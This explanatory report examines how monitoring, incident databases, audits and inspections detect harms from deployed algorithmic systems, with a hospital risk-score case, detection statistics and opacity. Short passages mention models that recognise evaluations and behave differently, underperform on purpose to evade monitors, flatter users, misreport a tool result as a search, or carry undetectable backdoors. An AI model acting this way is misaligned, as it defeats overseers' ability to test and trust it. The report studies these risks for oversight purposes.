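# How well internal monitoring, audits, incident records and inspections detect harms from deployed algorithmic systems

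## What has to happen for a harm to be detected

Algorithmic systems rank what people read and watch, answer their questions, estimate their risk of falling ill, sort their job applications and sometimes steer their cars. Developers usually test these systems before release. Once the systems are in use, several parties try to find out whether they hurt anyone: the companies themselves, groups that keep public records of failures, outside auditors, and public authorities. Each finds some harms and misses others, but it is hard to know how many they miss because undetected harms aren't counted.

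A deployed system is an algorithmic system in real use, together with the people, data and procedures around it. The developer builds the system and the deployer uses it. These may be different organisations, so the one that knows how the system works may not know what happened to the people affected.

### From harm to response

Many US hospitals and insurers run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give chronically ill patients specially trained nurses and extra primary-care visits. They choose patients using a commercial risk score whose designers treated past health spending as a stand-in for medical need, a common practice at the time according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) found that Black patients were considerably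 sicker than White patients with the same score. Because access to care is unequal, less money is spent on Black patients, so a model that predicts cost well will rank them too low for their actual health. Closing the gap would raise the share of Black patients who get the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Between that harm and any response to it lie six steps.

1. The harm leaves a trace. A patient whom no nurse ever calls does not experience an event. The trace is an illness that stays out of control.
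2. Someone records the trace. Here the signs of uncontrolled illness were in patients' medical data.
3. Someone recognises it as harm. One sick patient with a middling score looks like bad luck. The pattern appears only when somebody takes many patients with the same score and compares their health by race.
4. Someone attributes the harm to the system. Black patients had worse access to care with or without the score, so their poorer health already had an explanation that left the software out.
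5. Someone reports it to a person or body able to do something.
6. Someone acts, in this case by making the score predict something closer to illness.

The patients themselves would have found nearly all of this difficult. According to *Trust Is Not Enough*, an essay on accountability in Communications of the ACM, to contest a decision people need to know that a system was in use, whom to contact, and what the circumstances were. Even when a complaint is well informed, developers may attribute the error to unavoidable statistical noise and treat it as nobody's fault. Sociologists of law have long described similar obstacles outside software, where an injury must go through "naming, blaming, claiming" before it becomes a dispute. In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, an older article that Cambridge University Press put online in 2024, this means that a person has to perceive the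 injury, then hold someone responsible, then demand a remedy, and may drop out at any point.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar funnel, but only for getting a harm into a public database, and argues that the biases at its stages multiply. As a hypothetical illustration, if 80% of harms pass each of six steps, about 26% get through all six; if half pass each step, fewer than 2% do. In practice, some harms are more likely to get through than others. A chatbot that produces something shocking for an English-speaking user with a large following will probably clear every stage. The paper contrasts this with a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. No single claimant can afford to pursue the case, no journalist writes about it,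 and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone has identified the pattern.

### Four ways of detecting harm

Internal monitoring is any measurement of a deployed system by the organisation that builds or runs it. That organisation has the richest data on the system itself, including inputs, outputs, logs and complaints. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) describes how AI providers layer their checks. Fast classifiers screen inputs and outputs as they pass, slower and more thorough ones check whatever the fast ones flag, and periodic reviews of aggregated logs look for failures that both missed. But the organisation often lacks ground truth, meaning the real outcome against which it could check the system's output. For a hospital score, the ground truth is how ill the patient really is. For a chatbot that might give bad medical advice,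 it is what the user did next, which usually happens outside the chat. Internal monitoring therefore tends to fail at recognising harm. It can also fail at acting on it, since the organisation that finds the problem bears the cost of the repair.

In research that Sidhu and colleagues cite, humans rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of production incidents in generative AI cloud services. Operators have strong reason to set alarms for such incidents, so the share that depends on a human report is presumably higher for harm that shows up weeks later in somebody's life.

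Incident tracking means collecting reports of failures across many systems and companies. An incident is an event in which a deployed system caused or contributed to harm; a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The main public collections are the AI Incident Database, which relies on submissions from contributors, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD (an intergovernmental organisation for economic policy), and the AIAAIC Repository. They draw mostly on news reports. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that such records lack the activity logs, system details and information about tools that an investigator would want. When incident tracking misses a harm, it is usually because no one linked the harm to the system or no one reported it. Slow harms are the most likely to be missed. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe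 in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that growing dependence on a chatbot, or subtle persuasion by one, rarely produces a distinct event that someone could report.

Trackers also disagree about what to count. OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* separates incidents, where harm occurred, from "hazards", where it might have. The AI Incident Database counts "near harm" events as incidents, while the EU's AI Act leaves near misses out of the "serious incidents" that companies must report. The AIAAIC definition refers to a sudden event that becomes public, which on a strict reading would exclude the hospital score because it was not sudden. The OECD's wording would include it, since it covers a "circumstance" that indirectly leads to harm. Leaving out near misses is the bigger loss. Sidhu and colleagues note that safety staff in mature high-risk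 industries systematically collect them as early warnings, and no widely adopted equivalent exists for AI.

An external audit, such as the hospital study, is an examination by a party outside the organisation, with or without its cooperation. Auditors choose their own question, so they can catch a problem that the company's own measure hides. They work from records that a cooperating deployer opens to them, or from outputs they collect by using the product as a customer would. Audits therefore tend to fail early, when the trace of a harm is in files the auditor cannot reach, and also at the end, because an auditor can publish a finding but cannot order a change. They are also often done only once, while the system keeps changing.

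Regulatory inspection is an examination by a public authority with legal power to demand information. It is the strongest of the four methods on paper, but its weak step is reporting, because inspectors have to know what to ask for and much of that knowledge comes from reports that companies file about themselves. Mengesha and colleagues find that AI-specific reporting duties are narrow. Reports under the EU's AI Act go to different authorities, with no mandate to pool or publish them, and the California and New York laws reach only a handful of developers of the most advanced models. As of May 2026, they knew of no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports, although some sectors have their own rules, such as the US order to report crashes involving driver assistance.

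The four ways overlap only partly, because different people hold the data. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) traces the chain for AI products from the hosts that make a model available, through the firms that build applications on it, to the users and the people whom the use affects. A host may know which firms use its model but little about what happens to their customers, and an affected person may know the harm well without knowing that a model was involved. Knowledge about the hospital score was similarly divided among the commercial developer that made the model, the health systems that treated the patients, and the patients who experienced the illness.

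### Why testing before release cannot replace monitoring

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why developers cannot count on finding harms before deployment. Developers test mostly in controlled settings, which leave out the variety of real use. Many AI systems produce different outputs from the same input, so a good answer in testing does not guarantee a good answer in use. Some models can also detect when they are being evaluated, so they may behave differently after deployment.

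The way a system is used also changes. It may perform differently once somebody connects it to a web browser or another tool, and Stein and Dunlop add that nobody can foresee every consequence of two AI systems interacting. Testing a model with exam questions reveals little about its effects on society. Developers can try to list likely misuses beforehand, but Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, judge the methods immature and report that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

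A system's performance can also degrade through drift, a change over time in its inputs or in how they relate to outcomes. Tests before release cannot detect drift that happens later. For example, if insurers change what they pay for a common treatment, past spending no longer means what it did when the developer trained the score, even though the software is the same.

The hospital case shows, however, that monitoring after release helps only if the team measures the right thing. The bias came from using cost as a proxy for health, not from drift, and by some measures of predictive accuracy cost looked like an effective proxy. A team that compared predicted with actual cost every month could have kept getting reassuring results for years.

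### What monitoring can cover

In NIST AI 800-4, a report published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in March 2026, Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories. They drew on three workshops with more than 250 participants and a review of 87 papers. They focus on generative AI but consider the concepts relevant to other kinds of machine learning.

| Category | Question | Example |
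| --- | --- | --- |
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Noticing that a model has gone stale |
| Operational | Does service stay consistent across the infrastructure? | Measuring downtime on particular kinds of task |
| Human factors | Do people get clear, high-quality output? | Watching for a chatbot that flatters users by agreeing with their false beliefs |
| Security | Does the system withstand attack and misuse? | Checking whether a model underperforms on purpose to get past its monitors |
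| Compliance | Does the system follow the relevant laws and rules? | Checking that customers keep to the acceptable-use policy |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Finding out whether one group suffers more adverse events than others |

The hospital score might well have passed the functionality check, since its designers meant it to predict cost and it did. Its bias belongs under large-scale impacts, for which Rao and colleagues found there are still no agreed metrics. They say that best practices, validated methods and even common terminology are at an early stage across the whole field. A company that says it monitors its system may therefore mean anything from counting server errors to tracking patients' health.

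### Three failures that look alike from outside

When a harm goes on for years, there are three quite different things that may have gone wrong.

A harm may not be visible, either because no one holds data that would show it or because it is spread so thinly that no single case stands out. Rao and colleagues consider how incident reports could capture a harm that falls on thousands of people and is "potentially unobservable at the individual level".

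A visible harm can also go undetected because nobody looks for it. Participants in the NIST workshops brought up the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are easy to get instead of where the answer is likely to be. Clicks and response times are easy to get, but someone has to think of comparing the health of patients with equal scores and then do the work.

Somebody may also see the harm and not act. The participants described uncertainty about what to do when a monitor detects an anomaly, and about who has the authority to do it. An organisation may also understand a finding but decide that the fix costs too much.

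Each of these failures needs a different remedy. An invisible harm calls for new measurements or for access to data that are now held separately. If nobody looked, a duty to look might help. If somebody looked and then did nothing, more monitoring would mostly produce more reports that go unread. Telling these cases apart also takes different kinds of evidence. Showing that a harm was visible requires only evidence that the data existed and that a known method would have revealed the pattern. The hospital bias meets that test, because researchers found it in data on real patients. Their finding doesn't show whether anyone at the developer or in a hospital had noticed the bias earlier. Establishing that would take dated internal records or an account from someone who was there.

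## Theory: which harms can be seen in data at all

Some harms can't be detected even with access to every record. A harm may be too rare to appear in the available cases, or too small to distinguish from the ordinary rate of the same problem. For rare and small harms, the number of cases needed for detection can be calculated. A harm may also leave the data exactly as they would have been without it, in which case collecting more of the same data doesn't help.

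### Rare harms

Suppose a tester reads n conversations with a chatbot and finds nothing harmful. If each conversation has the same chance p of containing a harm, the probability of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p is about 3/n. Statisticians use 3/n as the approximate upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the true rate, and call this the rule of three. Finding no harm in 10,000 conversations is therefore compatible with a harm in about 1 of every 3,300.

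If a harm occurs in 1 of 100,000 conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it completely (0.99999^10,000 ≈ 0.905). At a billion conversations a day, the same harm would occur about 10,000 times a day. A tester would need about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Typical evaluation sets contain only hundreds to thousands of queries, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025).

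Drug safety researchers have used the rule of three for years, and their experience shows its limits. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a plan to follow 1,250 patients who took a painkiller. If none had liver trouble, the true rate would probably be below 2.4 per 1,000. But about 16 such events were expected among patients like these even without the drug, so the study added comparison groups who had not taken it. The rule therefore suits harms that would not occur without the system, such as a chatbot explaining how to build a bomb, but is little use for depression, which also affects people who have never used a chatbot.

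A count of zero also depends on how hard people looked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thorough the detection was, how many patients took part and for how long. If a reader of chat logs spots only half the harmful answers, the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 items of real ChatGPT traffic. By the rule of three, finding none would bound the rate at about 1 in 233,000. The paper's stated threshold is nearly seven times higher, at 0.00286%, or 1 in 35,000, because it assumes that the audit would reliably notice a new misbehaviour only after ten occurrences and allows for up to ten new kinds at once. A behaviour just under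 that threshold could occur more than 28,000 times in a billion messages. The threshold also depends on perfect detection at ten occurrences, and the paper's evidence for that is one fairly common behaviour that the method would have caught in hindsight.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that replays old conversations with a new model, mainly to forecast misbehaviour before release. The paper says that the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The replay also has to resemble real use. In one misbehaviour, the model used its browser as a calculator and presented the result as a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases of this per 100,000 messages and later measured 35.2. They traced most of that error to differences between the replay and the live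 product, which a larger sample would not have removed.

Some newer methods can estimate rare harms from fewer samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to an open model, Llama-3.1-8B. The model answered 1.6% of them harmfully when asked once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when asked 10,000 times each. Angell and colleagues then used a technique called importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They altered the model's internal activity so that it misbehaved more often, then gave each harmful answer less weight according to how much likelier the alteration had made it. An answer made a thousand times likelier, for example, would count as a thousandth of a case. The results matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

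It needs access to the model's internals, which outsiders rarely have with commercial systems. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a method that uses only the model's outputs. The method approaches a severe behaviour through a series of milder ones, so that a one-in-a-million event becomes several steps that are each fairly common.

Jones and colleagues instead estimate how likely each test query is to draw out the behaviour, even if it hasn't yet done so, and extrapolate from the trend among the ten riskiest. When they used 900 queries to forecast misuse across 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. That is useful for deciding whether to worry, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for estimating how many people a product will hurt.

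All three methods work only for harms that somebody can recognise in the output itself, so they can't estimate how often a plausible answer leads a user to stop taking a medicine.

### Alarms and base rates

Nobody can read a billion conversations, so companies rely on automated classifiers to flag suspicious ones. The reliability of a flag depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all conversations that involve the harm.

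Suppose 0.01% of conversations are harmful. The classifier has a sensitivity of 95%, so it flags 95 of every 100 harmful conversations, and a specificity of 99%, so it correctly passes 99 of every 100 harmless ones. In a million conversations this happens:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Passed | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

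Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are true, or 0.94%. In general,

share of true alarms = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)].

Specificity would have to rise to about 99.99% for half the alarms to be true. A second classifier with the same accuracy, applied only to the flagged conversations, would bring the share of true alarms close to half if its errors were unrelated to the first one's. But the errors often are related, because classifiers with similar training tend to misclassify the same wording.

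A company might track the total number of alarms instead of individual ones. If the harm doubled, from 100 cases per million conversations to 200, the expected number of alarms would rise from 10,094 to 10,188. Chance alone moves a count of that size by about 100 either way, so a single batch of a million would not show the doubling. A billion conversations would show it clearly, as long as the classifier stayed the same. But if its false-alarm rate rose from 1.00% to 1.01%, perhaps because users had started asking about a new topic, the count would rise by about as much. More traffic can't separate the two explanations, so someone has to check a sample by hand.

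### Small effects

Many of the harms people worry about are already common without the system. For instance, a feed might make insomnia slightly more frequent, but no single case would show that the feed caused it. Detecting the increase requires comparing people who were exposed to the system with people who weren't.

Let p₁ be the rate of the outcome without the system and p₂ the rate with it. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

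n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (the significance level), and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the power). For an outcome that affects 1 person in 1,000, a 10% rise is a change from 0.0010 to 0.0011, and n is about 1.6 million per group. A 5% rise would need about 6.4 million per group, because halving the difference roughly quadruples n.

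A 10% rise here is one extra case per 10,000 people, or 100,000 extra cases among a billion users. A large platform can easily put 3.3 million users into an experiment, but a hospital, an employer or an outside auditor can't.

These figures also assume a perfect record of who suffered the outcome. Suppose the measure catches every real case but wrongly counts 1% of everyone else, as a short questionnaire might. Real cases are then a small share of those counted, and the required sample size rises to about 17 million per group. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, warn that random errors of this kind usually push an estimate towards no effect. They add that drug studies are more prone to such errors when measuring safety outcomes, which researchers tend to define less precisely than benefits. The same is probably true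 of software, where companies define clicks far more precisely than distress.

Averages can hide harm too. If a product slightly helps nine in ten users and hurts the tenth nine times as much, the average effect is zero, however large the sample. Finding the harm requires comparing subgroups, and each subgroup needs its own 1.6 million people.

### What more data does not cure

Larger samples help with rare harms and small effects, but some problems remain however much data anyone collects.

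One obstacle is the lack of an unexposed comparison group. If a company switches every user to a new feed on the same day and anxiety rises over the following year, nobody can rule out the economy or the news as the cause. Comparing users with non-users seldom solves the problem, since people choose whether to use a product. Hammad and colleagues describe the same problem in medicine. Doctors tend to give a certain class of painkillers to patients already at risk of stomach bleeding, so the drugs can appear to cause bleeding that would have happened anyway. Similarly, lonely people may be more likely to use a companion chatbot. With a billion records, an analyst could then measure the gap in loneliness between users and non-users very precisely and still not know how much of it the chatbot caused. Small gaps are the most doubtful, because a modest unmeasured difference between the groups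 is enough to explain them.

Random assignment fixes this only if one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else. Statisticians call such effects interference. Suppose a platform gives half its users a feed that rewards angry posts. Those users write angrier posts, which the other half read. If distress rises by 10 points in the first group and 6 in the second, the estimated harm is 4 points. If it rises equally in both, the estimate is zero.

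The usual remedy is to assign each town or school as a whole, so that most of a person's contacts are in the same group. But people in the same town resemble each other, so each additional person adds less information. The required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people per cluster and ρ measures how alike they are. With 10,000 people per town and a ρ of just 0.001, the factor is 11, which raises a required sample of 1.6 million people per group to about 18 million.

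Delayed harms are harder to detect by enlarging the sample. A two-week trial of a homework chatbot can't measure its effect on exam results a year later, and by then the comparison group will probably have the chatbot too. Harms may also be diffuse, with small effects on sleep, schoolwork, friendships and much else. Someone who tests twenty such outcomes at 5% significance should expect one false finding on average, even if the product does nothing. The standard correction, which divides the 5% by twenty, nearly doubles the sample needed for each outcome, and the trial still misses harm to any outcome that nobody thought to list.

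Some outcomes can be seen only for people the system selected, a problem statisticians call selective labels. If a hiring tool picks 100 of 1,000 applicants and 80 of them do well, the employer sees an 80% success rate. But the employer's records would be the same whether 5% or 70% of the 900 rejected applicants would have done well. Screening more applicants would not reveal which is true. To find out, the employer would have to hire some applicants the tool rejects, ideally chosen at random. The hospital score did not have this problem because patients kept seeing doctors whether or not the programme chose them, so researchers could compare illness on both sides of the cut-off.

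### Predictions that change what they predict

Predictions that help cause the outcome they predict are the hardest case for monitoring. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) uses the term performativity for any causal influence of a prediction on its target. When a platform predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. Traffic forecasts can have the opposite effect. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that a route an app recommends as the fastest may become congested because so many drivers follow the advice.

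Monitoring can catch a self-defeating forecast, because it turns out wrong, but not a self-fulfilling one, because it turns out right. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that helps decide who gets ECMO, a scarce and risky treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The hospital withholds it from patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. Suppose the model predicts 8% survival for a certain group of transplant patients. They don't get the treatment, and 6% survive. A comparison of forecast and outcome would show the model to be reasonably accurate. If the technology has since improved, so that 30% of them would now survive with it, the hospital's records won't show it. (The percentages for this group are invented.) van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in *When accurate prediction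 models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*.

The mathematics makes the difficulty precise. Write θ for a model and D(θ) for the data that arise once that model is in use. Risk(θ, D) is the model's average error on data D. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a model θ* performatively stable if no other model has a smaller error on the data that θ* itself produces:

Risk(θ*, D(θ*)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ*)) for every model θ.

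At a stable point, the data give no reason to change the model, which the paper compares to an echo chamber. Another model might do much better on the data it would produce, but those data don't exist until somebody deploys it. Retraining on fresh data, the standard answer to drift, doesn't solve this problem. The paper shows that repeated retraining converges to a stable point when the data respond only weakly to the model and the error function is well behaved.

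A platform can also lower its measured error either by learning what people like or by steering them towards tastes that are easier to predict. A dashboard that tracks accuracy will show an improvement in both cases.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that social predictions can always be made accurate, however they influence the outcomes. Economists once feared that people's reactions to forecasts would make this impossible. The paper also proves that the accurate predictions are often undesirable, so a good accuracy record is weak evidence of safety wherever people act on the predictions. For a medical model, better evidence would come from patients whom doctors treated against its advice, or from similar hospitals that don't use it. Rao and colleagues list capturing feedback loops between people and AI among the open challenges of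 monitoring.

### Testing for change after release

Statisticians can at least offer tests with known error rates for systems whose predictions can be checked. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that such tests should be routine for medical AI. They cite a review which found that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

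They propose monitoring a model by comparing two samples, one from before release and one from after. One test checks whether the patient population has changed. Another checks whether performance has dropped by more than a tolerance τ that the hospital sets in advance. This second test starts from the hypothesis that M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ, where M₀ and M₁ are the model's scores before and after release, and raises an alarm only if the data make that hypothesis implausible. The user chooses the acceptable false alarm rate, often 5%, and can calculate how large a drop the test will probably catch.

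Checking whether a model has got worse is hard because it requires labels, the true outcomes for individual patients. Checking whether the patients have changed doesn't require labels, because the test compares only the inputs. By the sample-size formula above, detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% takes about 680 labelled cases from each period. That is manageable for a hospital as a whole, but if the fall affects only a group that makes up 2% of patients, each random sample would need about 34,000 people to include 680 from that group.

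Label-efficient methods need fewer labels because an algorithm picks the patients whose outcomes would be most informative, rather than sampling at random. Dolin and colleagues cite work in which the false-alarm guarantee still holds under this selection. They also discuss substitutes for the true outcome that are easier to obtain, such as billing codes, or readmission within 30 days instead of 90, but acknowledge that these can be noisy and degrade over time. Such substitutes call for caution, since the past spending used in the hospital score was also a convenient substitute.

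One proposed way to detect harm to a minority of patients is to compare where a model's errors fall as well as how many there are. A model that improves for younger patients and worsens for older ones may keep the same average accuracy, but its errors will be distributed differently across ages. Identifying the affected group and detecting gradual decline from limited data remain open problems.

The guarantees require the cases within each period to be independent draws from the same distribution, an assumption that an epidemic or a change of equipment partway through would violate. The test for a change in patients also assumes that the link between symptoms and disease has stayed the same, which, according to the paper, is typically impossible to verify without a separate test. The paper does not cover generative systems such as chatbots. If a hospital runs a hundred monitors, each with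 a 5% false alarm rate, about five will raise false alarms in each round even when nothing has changed, unless the hospital corrects for the number of tests.

Most of these tests have a more basic limit. They look for change, and the bias in the hospital score was there from the start. Dolin and colleagues also include a test against a fixed minimum standard, which could catch a fault present from the start, but only if the standard concerned patients' health and somebody applied it separately to Black patients.

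### Is accurate monitoring impossible in principle?

Yampolskiy (2024), in *On monitorability of AI*, argues that nobody can accurately monitor advanced AI systems. The claim depends on an unusual definition of monitorability as the ability to predict, for any input, which advanced capabilities a system might display, before it displays them.

Yampolskiy gives many reasons to doubt that anyone could reliably tell in advance what an AI system will do. The only way to learn what some complex systems will do may be to run them. Large models have acquired skills that nobody trained them for, and testers can't check for a skill that hasn't occurred to them. A system that recognises it is being observed might behave well until it is powerful enough not to need to. Yampolskiy also cites a result by Goldwasser and colleagues on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's output. They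 showed that a malicious developer can plant a backdoor that no efficient method can detect, even with the model's full code.

The theoretical result closest to a proof comes from van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, whom Yampolskiy cites. They asked whether an observer who inspects and monitors a robot's program can always tell that the robot will obey a given set of rules in every possible interaction, and concluded that the observer cannot. Results like this usually rest on undecidability, which means that no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every program. The standard argument imagines a robot that runs an arbitrary program Q step by step and breaks a rule if and only if Q finishes. An algorithm that could check every such robot correctly could also determine, for every Q, whether it ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do.

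The argument shows that no single method can always succeed for every program and every future. It doesn't rule out verifying a particular program, and it has no bearing on counting. Somebody who wants to know whether a chatbot got drug doses wrong more than once in 10,000 answers last month needs a random sample from a finite set of answers and a reliable way to judge each one. The rule of three works without any understanding of the program, and finding the bias in the hospital score did not require predicting what the software would do with every conceivable patient.

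Yampolskiy's other arguments are less conclusive. He says that emergent properties cannot be detected in advance "by definition", so this conclusion follows from how he defines the term. He also accepts that people may be able to predict some specific capabilities, and the forecasts of specific behaviours by Jones and colleagues are a modest example. He still calls monitoring systems in use crucial for catching drift, unexpected bias and attacks, and lists partial measures such as keeping complete logs.

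The remaining objection is that all the statistics above assume future cases will resemble the sample. A system that behaves well only when it detects a test would violate that assumption. Some evidence suggests that sampling from real use, or something very close to it, reduces this risk by removing most of the obvious signs of a test. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell tests from real use, it labelled 99% to 100% of conventional test transcripts as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. However, even a million clean conversations would not reveal a backdoor whose trigger nobody has typed yet.

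## What opacity hides, and from whom

The statistical limits on detection would apply even to someone who held every record, and in practice nobody does. A system is opaque to someone who needs to know how it works or what it does but cannot find out, so the same system can be opaque to one party and clear to another. For example, a social media feed's engineers may know exactly how it weighs a comment against a share, while many of its users don't know that it ranks posts.

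### Four kinds of opacity

In *How the machine "thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three causes of opacity in machine learning: deliberate secrecy, lack of technical literacy, and a mismatch between the scale at which machines compute and the way people reason. Each prevents different people from understanding a system and calls for a different remedy.

Secrecy hides information about a system from everyone outside the company, sometimes including the deployer that pays for the system. Companies keep this information secret for reasons such as protecting trade secrets and stopping people from gaming a ranking. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) reports that competition is making AI companies less open about their data and model designs, although some publish part of them. The law sometimes protects secrecy too. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From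 Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the risk assessment rules in California's privacy act do not oblige a business to divulge trade secrets. Because the company already has the information, a duty to show it to somebody would help, whether through confidential audits, legal rights to platform data or lawsuits. The essay on accountability in Communications of the ACM favours letting harmed people sue, partly because they could then demand information about the system from its owner. Some writers argue that developers choose this opacity and should be held responsible for what it hides.

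Some people have the information but lack the technical literacy to use it. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a summary of a yearly bias audit. The summary includes "impact ratios", which divide one group's selection rate by that of the group selected most often. The arithmetic is simple, but a rejected applicant has to know that the summary exists and what a ratio of 0.7 implies. *Transparent to whom* argues that holding algorithms accountable requires a critical audience for what companies disclose. Few applicants will become that audience by themselves, so a union or newspaper that employs someone who can read an audit is probably a more realistic remedy than teaching statistics to every job seeker.

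Scale makes large neural networks opaque even to their developers. Such a network combines billions of learned numbers, called weights, and their combined effect can't be reduced to a short list of reasons. Ananny and Crawford's *Seeing without knowing* reports that when Google's photo app labelled Black people as "gorillas", its engineers could not say precisely where the fault arose, although they had full access to the design. Simpler models help where they are accurate enough. Otherwise, the remedy has to come from research into how large networks work.

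Deployment adds a fourth kind of opacity, because no single party sees the whole chain from developer to deployer to affected person. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes what each investigator typically has after something goes wrong. The model's owner can examine the weights and training data. The firm that deploys the model has the logs, the prompts and a record of any tools the software used, but cannot look inside the model. An outside regulator starts with inputs and outputs. None of them necessarily knows what happened to the affected person afterwards.

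More openness by one party can't solve this, because the parties have to combine their records. A reference number that developer and deployer both stored with each decision would let an investigator match their files. Rao and colleagues list several obstacles to such sharing. Logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally pass on without consent, and vendors may have promised business customers to keep their data private. Even an anonymous identifier can reveal who a user is if an incident report also includes the time and details of what the user did. The deployer has no record of some use, such as when employees ask a chatbot work questions through their personal accounts.

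### Code, weights and effects

Ananny and Crawford set out ten limits to the idea, common in calls for transparency, that people who can see inside a system will know what it does. Several of these limits affect how well harm can be detected. Published code describes a system at one moment, and a system that keeps learning will later change. A company can also release so many records that the important ones are hard to find. Their main objection is that a system's behaviour depends on people and institutions as well as code, and they recommend examining all of these together instead of looking inside one component.

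Suppose two hospitals use the same risk model. In one, nurses treat the score as a suggestion and phone any patient who worries them. In the other, software books appointments for patients with the top 3% of scores, and nobody else gets a call. Patients with the same score will fare differently at the two hospitals, and an examiner could not learn this from the model's weights alone.

Cen and Alur reach a similar conclusion by examining what a company might disclose. The same training data can produce models that behave very differently, depending on the developer's later choices, and a description of the training procedure leaves the same uncertainty. When X, formerly Twitter, released the structure of its recommender without the weights, the public learned that half of the posts shown to a user came from accounts the user followed and half from other accounts, but couldn't determine from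 this which posts a teenager with an eating disorder would see.

The effect of Facebook's News Feed ranking was hard to see, even though its design was easy to understand. Around 2017 the ranking formula gave a "reaction", such as an angry face, five times the weight of a like. The company's data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic content or low-quality news. They could establish this only by examining the posts. According to Cen and Alur, Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and a whistleblower made it public in 2021. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have made the company justify the weighting.

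It is also possible to measure an effect without understanding its mechanism. Doctors gave patients aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it relieves pain. If a company randomly assigns a million users to a new feed and a million to the old one, and then compares how well they sleep, the difference estimates the effect of everything in the new feed, including parts that no engineer understands. (Interference between the groups can still distort it.)

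Such a comparison needs data on which version each person got and how they fared. These data can be missing even when the system's owner cooperates fully. For instance, New York's rules forbid bias auditors from inferring an applicant's race or sex, so that part of the analysis leaves out anyone who didn't state them.

### What an examiner can do with each level of access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) distinguished several forms of auditor access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) still uses most of their terms.

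| Access | What the examiner gets | What it makes possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box | Answers to queries of the examiner's choice | Test sets, hand-written attacks |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Searches for failures that use those probabilities as a guide |
| White-box | All weights and internal computations, and the ability to retrain the model | Stronger automated attacks, study of internal mechanisms, tests for dormant abilities |
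| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data, deployment details, internal test results | Tracing a fault to a dataset or a decision, checking how the company responded to its own findings |

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* uses "grey-box" to mean access to logs, prompts and other deployment records, but not to any of the model's internals. The term can also mean access to next-word probabilities, which are usually less useful than deployment records for finding harm to people.

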